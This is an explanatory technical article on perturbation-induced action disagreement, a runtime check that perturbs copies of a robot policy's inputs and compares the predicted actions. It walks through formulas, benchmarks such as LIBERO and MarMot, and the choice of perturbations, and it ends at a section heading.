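# Perturbation-induced action disagreement as a runtime check on robot control policies

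## What the check is and the robot policies it is applied to

Perturbation-induced action disagreement is a test of a robot's learned controller that runs while the robot is working. Suppose a robot arm is about to grasp a cup. A neural network uses a camera image to compute the arm's next motion, such as moving forward and slightly left, then closing the gripper. Before the arm moves, a separate program shifts a copy of the image a few pixels sideways and runs the network on it. The cup and the arm haven't moved, so the network should compute nearly the same motion. If it does, the arm goes ahead. If it computes a motion toward empty table to the right of the cup, its output for this image depends on details that should hardly matter, and the program can raise a warning.

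The check perturbs the network's input, reruns the network on the altered copy, and compares the new action with the original one. The robot never executes the new action. The action disagreement is a number that measures how much the two actions differ. Some disagreement is normal, since moving the cup four pixels left in the image may mean that the robot should reach slightly further left. Disagreement out of proportion to the shift is the warning sign.

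Images also shift when a robot's camera moves. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robustness to hardware changes, lists bumped and remounted cameras among the ordinary differences between the robot that supplied the training data and the robot in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another robustness benchmark, attributes failures under a moved camera to models misjudging where the target object is. The check changes only a copy of the image, not the camera's position.

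Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested the check on a robot model in simulation. They applied small random jitters to one camera image, collected the resulting actions and averaged their variance. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a similar check but perturbed the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its input. Both checks compare actions in the same way, but a network's actions can be stable under one kind of perturbation and unstable under the other, so results from perturbing weights are only indirect evidence about perturbing inputs.

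### What a policy takes in and puts out

The learned controller is a policy, a function that maps the robot's observations, and often an instruction, to actions. An observation usually consists of one or more camera images plus the robot's own joint angles and gripper position. The instruction is ordinary text, such as "pick up the cup and place it in the box," which Lee and Har gave to a real arm. At each moment, the policy typically outputs seven numbers, three for the movement of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, then train it further to imitate recorded demonstrations.

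Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single inference. In Lee and Har's simulations, one model produced chunks of ten actions, or seventy numbers per inference, and the robot carried out all ten before the policy ran again. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an alternative in which the robot executes only the first few actions before the policy predicts again, so consecutive chunks overlap. The choice matters for any check of this kind because the check can compare predictions only once per inference, and the arm then follows a single prediction until the next inference.

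Current VLA models use different methods to produce the numbers that make up an action, and the method determines whether the model also outputs a confidence value. Some surveys use finer categories (*LIBERO-RIG* lists four families), but the models relevant here each use one of three methods.

**Discrete tokens.** *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters that represents actions as tokens. For each of the seven action dimensions, its developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training actions into 256 equal bins. They then replaced rarely used entries in the underlying language model's vocabulary with these bins. The model outputs each action as a sequence of seven tokens. For every token, the network computes a score for each candidate, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities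 can be used to measure confidence, though the measure may not be reliable. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses normalized entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely.

**Direct regression.** Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, rebuilt OpenVLA as OpenVLA-OFT. They replaced the token layer with a small network that maps the model's internal state to continuous values, and trained it to minimize the average absolute difference from the demonstrated actions. OpenVLA-OFT computes a whole chunk of actions in one forward pass (one evaluation of the network), whereas OpenVLA needs one pass per token. It outputs a single value for each dimension of each action, without alternatives or probabilities, so the output doesn't show whether a prediction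 is well supported by demonstrations or amounts to a guess.

**Flow-based generation.** The model that Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, present begins each chunk as random noise, one random number for every entry. The network then predicts a velocity, the direction in which those numbers should move given the observation, and ten small steps turn the noise into a usable chunk. If *x* stands for the numbers, *s* for progress from 0 to 1, *o* for the observation and *v* for the network's output, each step is

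*x*(*s* + 0.1) = *x*(*s*) + 0.1 · *v*(*x*(*s*), *s*, *o*).

Because the starting point is random, the policy can produce different chunks from the same observation. For instance, it may grasp from the left on one run and from the right on the next. This variation is sampling noise, unrelated to any perturbation of the input.

A flow-based model implicitly assigns a probability density to every chunk it could produce. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that computing this density requires solving an additional differential equation that contains the divergence of the velocity field, which is computationally impractical in high dimensions. They also describe flow matching, the method used to train such models, as the state of the art, so this problem affects the strongest models. *VLAConf* (2026) concludes that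 confidence estimates designed for action tokens cannot transfer directly to flow-based policies. Action disagreement needs only the actions, which all of these models output.

### Why anyone wants a check during operation

A runtime monitor scores the policy during operation and can raise a warning. In the typical failure Mahato and Ren describe, the motion begins reasonably, drifts after some visual change, and passes the point of recovery before any action looks obviously wrong. A person watching the arm may therefore notice too late. Agia argues that more training data will not remove the need for a monitor, because a robot in an uncontrolled setting will eventually meet conditions that make it go wrong. For Agia, the monitor must predict as early as possible whether the current attempt will fail, using only the observations and actions so far.

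During operation, nobody has the correct action to compare a robot's action with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In a simulator, a program has access to the position of every object and can test at the end whether the gripper holds the apple. But Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* that someone still has to write a suitable test for each instruction, and that a pass or fail reveals little about the quality of the motion leading up to it.

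When testers can't tell whether a single output is correct, they usually turn to metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still run a sine program on 0.7 and −0.7. If one answer isn't the negative of the other, the program has a bug.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars with a tool called DeepTest. They tested networks that compute a steering angle from a camera image by altering the images with blur, brightness changes, small shifts and simulated rain, and checking that the angle stayed about the same. Requiring identical angles would have produced many false reports, so they allowed the squared error on an altered image to be up to a chosen multiple of the average squared error on the original images. They found thousands of faulty outputs with this rule, but it measures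 error against angles recorded from human drivers, and a vehicle on the road has no such record for its current image.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's fog and rain looked artificial, and trained an image generator on internet video to produce convincing snow and heavy rain. For the history of the runtime check, their comparison rule matters more than their weather. They counted a case as inconsistent whenever the two steering angles differed by more than a fixed bound:

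|*f*(original image) − *f*(altered image)| > ε.

Every term in the formula comes from running the network twice, so the check needs no human labels and a robot can compute it in the middle of a task.

DeepTest and DeepRoad worked offline on stored images. Valle and colleagues also test offline, but with VLA models, and compare the complete paths of a simulated arm across 9,320 pairs of runs. A robot in operation gets one attempt, so it cannot compare complete paths, only predictions at a given moment. MarMot, a monitor for self-driving systems, makes this kind of comparison at runtime. Mahato and Ren's scores for OpenVLA also compare predictions at a given moment, but they analyzed the scores afterward and did not connect them to a live alarm.

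### Benchmarks and measures

Most of the relevant experiments use two simulated benchmarks. *LIBERO* (2023) contains manipulation tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. It has separate suites for spatial layout, objects and goals, plus a mixed suite whose ten long tasks are often called LIBERO-10. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends it with changed objects, starting positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. According to *LIBERO-RIG*, the best open models now complete 93 to 98 percent of episodes on the original benchmark. The extension is useful for studying monitors because the original leaves few failures to detect.

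A monitor is better the more clearly its scores separate failures from successes. In an invented example, a robot makes nine complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the monitor records the highest disagreement score in each.

| Outcome | Highest score in each rollout |
|---|---|
| Failed (4) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Succeeded (5) | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Here, the failure has the higher score in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible failure-success pairs, so AUROC is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

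AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold. With the threshold set at 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four failures, a true-positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly interrupts one of the five successes, a false-positive rate of 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successes the monitor does not interrupt, which here is (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775. Plain accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. In one of the LIBERO-PRO suites that Lee and Har ran, the policy succeeded in 97.8 percent of rollouts. A monitor that never gave a warning would have an accuracy of 97.8 percent on that suite but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

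Lee and Har score whole rollouts, as in the table, while Mahato and Ren score individual time steps and test whether the steps shortly before a failure rank above other steps. AUROCs from the two setups are not comparable. Scoring time steps is arguably harder, since it concerns when a failure is coming as well as whether one is.

### Fragile, unfamiliar and wrong

A policy's output is fragile if a small change to the input changes the output a lot. An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the policy's training data. An action is wrong if it does not help accomplish the task. Each of these can occur without the others, though people who discuss robot reliability easily confuse them.

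A policy can act correctly on unfamiliar inputs. The suite with the 97.8 percent success rate had objects with colors, textures or sizes that the policy had not trained on. Römer and colleagues point out more generally that, for modern generalist policies, a shift in the observations does not by itself reliably predict failure. Policies can also fail on familiar tasks. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images, even though its developers had fine-tuned it for those tasks.

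Fragile actions can also be good ones. If there are two equally good ways to grasp a cup, a shift of a few pixels may switch the policy from one to the other. The disagreement is then large even though either grasp would have worked.

The check may miss a wrong action that stays stable when the input is perturbed. Zhou and colleagues asked models to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood, and when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it carried out nearly the same motion. A policy that repeats a memorized motion despite changes this large would probably also show little disagreement when the image shifts by a few pixels, and a monitor that relied on disagreement alone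 would let the arm continue.

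## Computing the disagreement score

The disagreement score measures how widely a policy's predictions spread when it processes several slightly different versions of one observation. A monitor computes it in five steps:

1. Take the current observation, meaning the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction.
2. Make *K* copies and perturb each one, for instance by shifting its image a few pixels in a random direction. Leave the rest of the observation alone.
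3. Run the policy on every copy and record the predicted action or action chunk.
4. For each dimension of the action, such as sideways motion, compute the variance of the *K* predictions.
5. Average these variances over the dimensions and, if the policy predicts chunks, over the steps of the chunk.

As a formula,

*D* = 1/(*H* · *d*) · Σₕ Σⱼ *V*(*h*, *j*), where *V*(*h*, *j*) = 1/*K* · Σₖ [*a*(*k*, *h*, *j*) − *m*(*h*, *j*)]².

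*D* is the score, *H* is the number of steps in the chunk (1 for a single action), and *d* is the number of action dimensions, usually seven. *a*(*k*, *h*, *j*) is the policy's prediction from copy *k* for dimension *j* at step *h*, and *m*(*h*, *j*) and *V*(*h*, *j*) are the mean and variance of these predictions over all copies. Mahato and Ren used this score for single actions. Lee and Har used the full formula for chunks, but perturbed the weights instead of altering the inputs.

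Implementations differ in small ways that matter when someone copies a threshold from one to another. Lee and Har count the unperturbed policy as one of their five variants. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), which describes a method that crops the image when a policy's actions disagree, divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*. With four copies, that raises every variance by a third without changing which observations score highest. It also averages standard deviations instead of variances. This can change the ranking, because averaging variances gives more weight to one large disagreement than to several small ones. Suppose two dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 1 at one moment, and 0 and 1.8 at another. The average standard deviation is higher at the first moment (1 against 0.9), but the average variance is higher at the second (1.62 against 1).

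### A worked example

Suppose a robot's hand has to move past a bottle, and the policy predicts its sideways motion in millimetres, with positive numbers to the right. The policy predicts 9, 10, 11 and 10 from four altered copies of its input. The mean is 10, the squared deviations are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the variance is 2/4 = 0.5. A moment later the predictions are 10, −8, 11 and −9. The mean is 1, the squared deviations are 81, 81, 100 and 100, and the variance is 362/4 = 90.5.

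In the second case, the policy passes the bottle on the right for two copies and on the left for the other two. Either route may be fine, but the average of the four actions, 1 mm to the right, sends the hand almost straight into the bottle. Executing the mean of several actions could therefore be worse than executing any one of them.

Combining actions has had mixed results. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that executing a consensus action worked less well than executing the policy's canonical one. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a learned agent for aligning crystals moved more directly toward its target when it averaged its actions over mirrored and rotated images. Averaging is safer when the predictions cluster around a single motion.

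Kim and Choi (2026), in *Task-Specialized Language-Conditioned Models for Fine-Grained Robotic Manipulation*, avoid the problem for two of their five tasks. They run the policy on the original images and seven copies with altered brightness and contrast, then execute the medoid, the prediction with the smallest total distance to the others. In the bottle example, 10 and −8 tie for medoid, and both actions take the robot around the bottle. Because this method selects the action to execute, the robot may execute one predicted from an altered copy, which never happens when the copies are used only to check the policy.

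Variance alone can't distinguish two tight clusters from a broad scatter. The scattered predictions −11.8, −3.3, 5.3 and 13.8 have a variance of about 90.5, the same as the two clusters. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead uses entropy, which it calculates by dividing the space of actions into cells and measuring how evenly the predictions fill them. With cells 5 mm wide, the agreeing predictions have an entropy of 0 bits, the two clusters 1 bit and the scatter 2 bits. But entropy doesn't reflect the distance between clusters, so two clusters 200 mm apart would also have an entropy of 1 bit. The paper's method samples repeatedly from one unaltered observation, although the same calculation would work on altered copies of it.

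### Distance from the original action

A monitor can also measure how far the altered copies' actions lie from the original action, without asking how much they differ from one another. For one dimension, with *a*(0) as the original prediction and *m* as the mean over the altered copies,

average of [*a*(*k*) − *a*(0)]² = variance of the *a*(*k*) + [*m* − *a*(0)]².

The two measures differ by the last term. If the original prediction is 10 mm and four darkened copies all produce 20 mm, the variance across the copies is 0 but the average squared distance from the original is 100. The last term is usually small when perturbations shift predictions randomly to both sides, because the shifts tend to cancel. When perturbations such as darkening shift all the predictions the same way, the term can be large, and the variance then misses most of the effect. Including the original among the copies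 helps only partly, since the variance of 10, 20, 20, 20 and 20 is 16.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) uses an unsquared distance of this type to find which regions of an image affect a VLA model's actions.

Distance from the original action is a poor measure when the perturbation should change the action. For self-driving cars, *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the distance from the expected action. For example, mirroring the camera image should reverse the sign of the steering angle. A network that steers 0.20 to the right on the original image should steer 0.20 to the left on the mirrored one. If it steers only 0.05 to the left, the score is 0.15. For a robot arm and a shifted image, the expected correction is harder to compute because it depends on the camera's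 position and on how far away the object is.

### Units and weights

The basic formula averages quantities with different units. Suppose the standard deviation across the copies is 5 mm for sideways motion and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) for one rotation, and half the copies open the gripper (1) while the other half close it (0).

| Action dimension | Variance, lengths in metres | Variance, lengths in millimetres |
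|---|---|---|
| Sideways motion | 0.000025 | 25 |
| Rotation | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Gripper | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gripper contributes 99 percent of the total disagreement when lengths are in metres but 1 percent when they are in millimetres. With millimetres, a monitor would barely detect that the policy's actions vary between holding and releasing the object.

Results in *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for VLA models, suggest that the gripper dominates the unweighted sum in practice. *SAFE* sampled ten actions from each unaltered observation and added up the variances across action dimensions. For the flow-based model π0 on the training tasks, the total variance detected failed rollouts with an AUROC of 0.772. The gripper's variance alone did practically as well, while translation alone was at chance (0.494). For a related model, π0-FAST, the total again matched the gripper (both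 about 0.77), so the sum hid the more useful signal from rotation, which reached 0.81 alone. These figures come from repeated sampling, and the balance between dimensions could be different for perturbed images.

The usual remedy is to divide each variance by the square of a typical scale *s*(*j*) for that dimension, then apply weights *w*(*j*) that sum to one:

*D* = 1/*H* · Σₕ Σⱼ *w*(*j*) · *V*(*h*, *j*) / *s*(*j*)².

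Each action dimension can be divided by its range in recorded data, which *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses to set the size of its cells. Kim and Choi compute disagreement in the normalized units of the policy's output. But if the demonstrations barely vary in one rotation dimension, its range is tiny, and dividing by it turns harmless jitter into a large score.

The weights depend on the task. Hancock and colleagues keep only translation, because their arm starts directly above the object and they found that rotation and gripper commands had little effect on success. A score with these weights would not detect a gripper that opens too early. Converting joint commands into hand positions before comparing them can also help. A seven-joint arm can reach one point with many joint configurations, so predictions with different joint commands may still put the hand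 in the same place. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* makes this conversion and reports no improvement from adding the hand's orientation.

Some details can spoil the score without any visible error:

- A policy's output may contain unused dimensions that pad it to a standard length. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which trains policies to act alike across camera views, compares only the seven active ones.
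- Some gripper outputs are continuous, with a cut-off between open and closed. Hancock and colleagues set theirs at 0.7. Predictions of 0.69 and 0.71 are almost equal but have opposite effects, so the monitor should apply the cut-off before it compares them.
- Angles wrap around. Orientations of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but an ordinary variance treats them as nearly opposite.

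### Tokens and chunks

For a policy that outputs tokens, the simplest score is the fraction of tokens that change. If an altered copy of the image changes two of OpenVLA's seven tokens, the fraction is 2/7, and the monitor averages this fraction over all the copies. The fraction needs no units, but it counts a move to the next bin the same as a jump across the whole range. If the 256 bins of one dimension cover 40 mm, neighbouring bins are about 0.16 mm apart, so a change of one bin has almost no physical effect. Decoding each token to its numerical value and using the variance formula takes the size of each change into account.

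*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) explains that each token in a token policy depends on the earlier ones. A perturbation that changes the first token can therefore also change the gripper token at the end, even if it has no direct effect on the gripper. The decoded disagreement still fairly measures how the complete action changes, but it doesn't show which dimension was fragile to begin with. π0-FAST's tokens encode frequencies of the motion instead of separate movements, so one changed token can affect many steps of the chunk. This is another reason to decode the tokens before measuring disagreement.

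With chunks, the score depends on which steps are included. Averaging over all of them can hide a brief disagreement. If half the copies close the gripper at step 6 of a ten-step chunk and the other half close it at step 7, the gripper's variance is 0.25 at step 6 and 0 at the other nine steps, so the average is 0.025. Steps the robot will never execute also dilute the score or add irrelevant disagreement. *Look Where It Matters* includes only the steps the robot will execute before the next inference.

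Kim and Choi score each step separately. In two of their tasks, the robot executes at least four steps, then stops before the first step whose disagreement exceeds 0.11, and the policy predicts a new chunk. This raised success at inserting letters into slots from 55 to 95 percent. They also tried the rule on a block-placing task but dropped it; success there fell from 96.4 to 93.6 percent in one set of episodes. They measure disagreement between predictions that use the same images but different random noise, so the result supports scoring steps separately but is not evidence about perturbing the input.

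Small disagreements can also add up. Suppose each action is a displacement and two copies differ from their mean by +1 mm and −1 mm at every one of ten steps. The variance is 1 mm² at each step, but the predicted final positions are 20 mm apart, with a variance of 100 mm². If the differences alternated in sign, the variance at each step would still be 1 mm², but the two paths would end at the same place. Adding up the displacements before computing the variance therefore distinguishes real divergence from jitter.

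### Separating sampling noise from sensitivity to the input

If a policy's actions are partly random, some of the disagreement across altered copies is only sampling noise. Let *A* be one dimension of the action and *X* the randomly altered input. The law of total variance splits the variance of *A* into two parts:

Var(*A*) = E[Var(*A* | *X*)] + Var(E[*A* | *X*]).

The first term on the right is the average variance at a fixed input, which is the sampling noise. The second is the variance of the mean action across inputs, which is the sensitivity the check is meant to measure. Suppose a policy predicts 8 or 12 mm with equal probability for one altered image, and 9 or 13 mm with equal probability for another. The variance for each image is 4 mm². The means are 10 and 11 mm, so the variance of the means is 0.25 mm². The total is 4.25 mm², of which 94 percent is sampling noise.

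The cleanest remedy is to start every copy from the same noise. In the example, the predictions would then be 8 and 9, or 12 and 13, and the variance would be 0.25 in both cases. Lee and Har do this so that only the weights differ between their variants. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, also start from a fixed noise chunk when they read a flow-based model's internal state to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) fixes the noise for a similar purpose. The result still depends on the noise chosen. From one starting point the policy may reliably grasp from the left, while from another a small change to the image may switch the grasp from one side to the other. Averaging over several starting points makes the score more stable but multiplies the number of runs.

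For token policies, the monitor can decode deterministically by always taking the most probable token. Mahato and Ren write that they sampled OpenVLA's actions. If they drew tokens at random, their score includes sampling noise as well as sensitivity to the jitter. Direct-regression policies have no sampling noise, so *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* marks the sampling-based score for OpenVLA-OFT as not applicable.

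If the monitor can't control the noise, it can measure the noise on unaltered copies of the input and subtract it. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a suitable baseline called execution variability, which is the spread of actions over repeated runs on an identical input. The paper reports it as a standard deviation, but the subtraction has to use variances because the law is a sum of variances. The subtraction also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the amount of sampling noise.

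Subtraction needs many runs to be reliable. Valle, Lu and colleagues used four, the most their hardware could hold. If the noise is normally distributed with a true variance of 4, a variance estimate from four runs is typically off by about 3.3. That error is much larger than the sensitivity of 0.25 in the example above, so the difference would often be negative.

Sampling noise affects distance scores too. If a monitor draws one action from the original image and another from the altered image, the two will usually differ even when the alteration has no effect. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm, they differ by about 2.3 mm on average. Agia faced a similar problem when comparing successive chunks, which may differ because of random sampling or because the policy switches to another way of doing the task. Agia draws many chunks each time and compares their distributions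 with a statistical distance. The same approach would work for original and altered images, but it would require many more samples.

### Policies with memory

Some policies, such as recurrent neural networks, carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Running such a policy on altered copies of an image changes that state, so the check could affect the robot's later actions even though the robot never executes the actions computed from the copies. With eight copies, the state would include information from nine images for a single moment instead of one.

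To prevent this, the monitor saves the policy's state, runs the policy on the real observation, and keeps the action and the new state. It restores the saved state before running the policy on each altered copy and discards the state that results. After the check, it puts back the new state from the real observation. If the policy draws random numbers, the monitor should also save and restore the random number generator's state. Otherwise, switching on the check changes the robot's behaviour, and engineers can't compare runs with and without it.

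Ayerdi and colleagues propose keeping two states for a recurrent driving network, one built from the real images and one from the altered images. This tests what the network would have done if every image so far had been altered, for example made a little darker, whereas restoring the real state each time tests its sensitivity to a single altered image. Keeping two states can reveal effects that build up slowly, but the states may drift apart until the comparison reflects old differences more than the current decision.

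When a policy without an internal state takes several recent images as input, the monitor should apply the same shift to all of them. Shifting only the newest image by four pixels makes the whole scene appear to jump sideways, and the policy may respond to that apparent motion.

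## Choosing which input changes to make

A perturbation can test a policy only if the tester knows in advance what it should do to the correct action. A slightly darker image should leave the action as it was, and a mirrored road should reverse the steering. If *T* is the change to the observation *o*, and *c* gives the correct action for any observation, there has to be a known function *g* such that

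*c*(*T*(*o*)) = *g*(*c*(*o*)).

For a darker image, *g* returns the action unchanged, and for a mirrored road it reverses the action's sign. As in any metamorphic test, the monitor uses only the policy's two actions and *g*, so it can run without knowing the correct action.

Ayerdi and colleagues also require that the system be able to handle the altered input. If none of the robot's cameras could produce the altered image, the policy may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the original decision.

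The method in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* takes a majority vote over the actions that OpenVLA predicts from the original image and several altered copies. Voting alone succeeded in 50 percent of episodes on LIBERO's object suite, compared with 64 percent for unmodified OpenVLA. Adding more altered copies generally lowered success, which the paper attributes to noise from low-quality views. The altered copies evidently produced worse actions often enough to outvote good ones. In a monitor, such copies would raise the disagreement score even when the original action was fine.

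### Five relations for lane-keeping

Ayerdi and colleagues' driving monitor, MarMot, is the clearest runtime example. They tested it on a small rover that follows a road marked with colored tape and on a simulated car. Each of its five relations pairs a change to the camera image with the steering that should result.

| Relation | Change to the image | Expected steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce brightness | Subtract 77 from every pixel value (0 to 255), stopping at 0 | Same |
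| Increase contrast | Set the color saturation of every pixel to 50 (0 to 255) | Same |
| Add noise | Alter each pixel by a random 0 to 20 percent | Same |
| Blur | Average over a 1 × 5 strip of pixels | Same |
| Horizontal flip | Mirror the image | Reversed |

The second relation's name is misleading, because setting every saturation to 50 washes out vivid colors and tints gray ones. In the usual conversion, pure red and pure white both become the same pale pink, so pure red tape on a pure white floor would vanish. Real tape and floors have less extreme colors, but a change that sounds harmless can still remove visual information the policy needs.

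Ayerdi and colleagues checked their parameters by looking through the altered images to make sure the road was still easy to see. They also let the networks drive on altered images in normal conditions, and the networks drove correctly. The second check is more convincing, because a network may be unable to use an image that looks clear to a person.

The flip can expose a fault that the other four relations miss. Suppose a network has stopped responding to the road and always steers 0.1 to the right. Darkening, noise and blur leave its output at 0.1, so the disagreement is zero. On a mirrored image, the network should steer 0.1 to the left but still steers 0.1 to the right, so the disagreement is 0.2. On the rover, the flip also detected a larger share of anomalies than any of the other four relations.

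Flipping the image left to right works only if the camera is in the middle of the vehicle and left and right are interchangeable in the task. Ayerdi and colleagues point out that it would not work for overtaking, which is usually possible on only one side. If the correct manoeuvre is to pull out to the left, the relation requires the network to pull out to the right when the image is mirrored, but overtaking on the right may be forbidden. A network that does not pull out to the right would then violate the relation despite behaving sensibly.

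Robot arms have even more asymmetries. In one LIBERO task, the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and another mug on the right plate. Mirroring the image without rewriting the instruction would swap the plates, and the arm's joint readings would no longer match the image.

### Brightness, blur and pixel noise on robot arms

The equivalent of MarMot's driving check for robot arms is to run whole episodes on altered images and see whether the policy still succeeds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with seven VLA models in *LIBERO-MOR*, to measure robustness rather than to choose perturbations for a monitor. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to 40 LIBERO tasks, and divided each success rate by the model's normal one. I'll call this ratio retention; 100 percent means the disturbance didn't lower the success rate.

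By this measure, π0.5 kept 77 percent of its success under changed lighting but only 34 percent under motion blur, averaged over the three strengths. UniVLA, another of the seven, kept between 58 and 65 percent under pixel noise, lighting changes and camera shake, but only 2 percent under motion blur. A third model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 percent at every strength of motion blur tested. A perturbation that suits one policy may be useless for another, so each policy needs its own check.

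Even the mildest motion blur, with a 5-pixel kernel, cut π0.5's success from 97 percent to about 65 percent, so it would fail MarMot's driving check. That check is stricter than a monitor needs, because the policy acted on altered images throughout these episodes and its errors could build up, whereas a monitor alters only copies of the images. Still, if a policy generally works badly on blurred images, its disagreement will be high both when it is doing well and when it is failing, and the score will separate the two poorly.

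Of the three changes, a modest change in brightness is the easiest to justify for a robot arm, because every object stays in the same place and keeps its outline. It fails when pixel values reach the ends of their range. Subtracting 77 turns both 20 and 60 into 0, so a black mug on a dark table may disappear. Chen and colleagues changed the simulated lights instead of subtracting from pixels, so their figures are only a rough guide to the effect of subtraction. Changes to color need more care when the instruction names a color, such as "yellow plate."

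Pixel noise also leaves objects in place in the image, and it resembles what a real camera produces in dim light. Because the noise is random, every copy is different, which suits a score based on variance. Darkening the image by a fixed amount produces the same copy each time, so the monitor has to vary the amount or measure the distance from the original action.

Blur removes detail that matters more at some stages of a task than at others. While the arm is crossing the table toward a cup, the correct motion hardly depends on the exact edge of the handle. Once the fingers are about to close around the handle, the exact edge matters, and the blurred image may no longer contain enough information to determine the correct action.

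### Why an image shift is a hard case

Shifting the image moves the target's apparent position. For a simple camera model, the apparent sideways movement of an object is

movement = distance from camera × pixels shifted / focal length in pixels.

With a focal length of 250 pixels, a 4-pixel shift corresponds to 12.8 mm for a cup 0.8 metres away and 19.2 mm for a cup 1.2 metres away. If the policy reaches 13 mm further left for the nearer cup, it may be responding correctly to the image it received.

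The shift also moves the arm and gripper in the image, which makes the correct response harder to define. Some policies may steer by the gap between gripper and cup, which the shift doesn't change, so their action should stay the same. Others may combine the cup's position in the image with the arm's joint readings. Because the shift doesn't change those readings, the cup appears to these policies to have moved relative to the gripper, and their action should change. No one can tell which response is right without knowing how the policy works internally.

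Valle and colleagues faced a related problem when they moved the target object itself in a simulator. They didn't require an exact correction. Their relation accepts a range:

α · (distance the target moved) ≤ difference between the two paths ≤ β · (distance the target moved).

The lower bound catches a robot that ignores the move, and the upper bound catches one that overreacts. A runtime monitor could apply this idea to shifted images. With a lower bound of 0 and β = 1.5, it would accept any change of up to about 19 mm in the direction of the shift for the nearer cup, which covers both kinds of policy. A jump of 80 mm, or a clear move in the opposite direction, would count as disagreement. If the predicted chunk covers only part of the reach, the bound has to shrink accordingly. Such a rule requires an estimate of the distance to the target, and no experiment has yet shown how well it works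 on a robot.

Shifting an image by 4 pixels leaves an empty 4-pixel strip at one edge. In a separate robustness test, Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image and filled the exposed area with black. A real camera that moved slightly would show more of the room there, so a policy might react to the black border instead of the shift. Cropping all the copies from a slightly larger original image avoids this problem.

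### Covered objects and reworded instructions

Covering part of the image can remove information that the task requires. Occlusion was the most damaging of the 22 disturbances that Chen and colleagues tried, with an average retention of 33 percent. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a benchmark in which objects block the camera's view, offers more direct evidence that missing information is part of the cause. The paper's method for handling blocked views succeeded in 65 percent of episodes with one camera view and 74 percent when it also received a second, real view.

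If a black rectangle hides the target cup, a changed action may be reasonable, and an unchanged one may mean that the policy is repeating a memorized motion. A rectangle in a random place is worse than one in a known place, because it covers the cup in some copies of the image and an empty corner in others. The monitor can't interpret the resulting disagreement without a record of what each rectangle covered.

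Rewording the instruction seems safer, because "grab the apple" calls for the same motion as "pick the apple." Valle and colleagues use such synonyms as one of their relations. But a policy can pass this test by ignoring the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. On LIBERO's object suite, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5 to 13 percent. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real arms.

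Agreement between reworded instructions is weak evidence that a policy has understood the task. A monitor can pair a reworded instruction with one that ought to change the action, such as one that names another visible object. Valle and colleagues use a rule of this type, in which changing "pick the apple" to "don't pick the apple" must produce a clearly different path. When the instruction ought to change the action, too little disagreement is the warning sign.

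How informative the pair is depends on the scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98 to 65 percent on the object suite and from 98 to 12 percent on the goal suite, where the same scene allows several tasks. The instruction matters more to a policy when the image alone doesn't determine the task. They also found that changing the instruction altered the policies' intermediate action predictions even though it rarely redirected the arm. A small change in the action therefore doesn't prove that the policy is following the new instruction, so the monitor should compare the direction of the motion as well as its size.

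### Changing one region at a time

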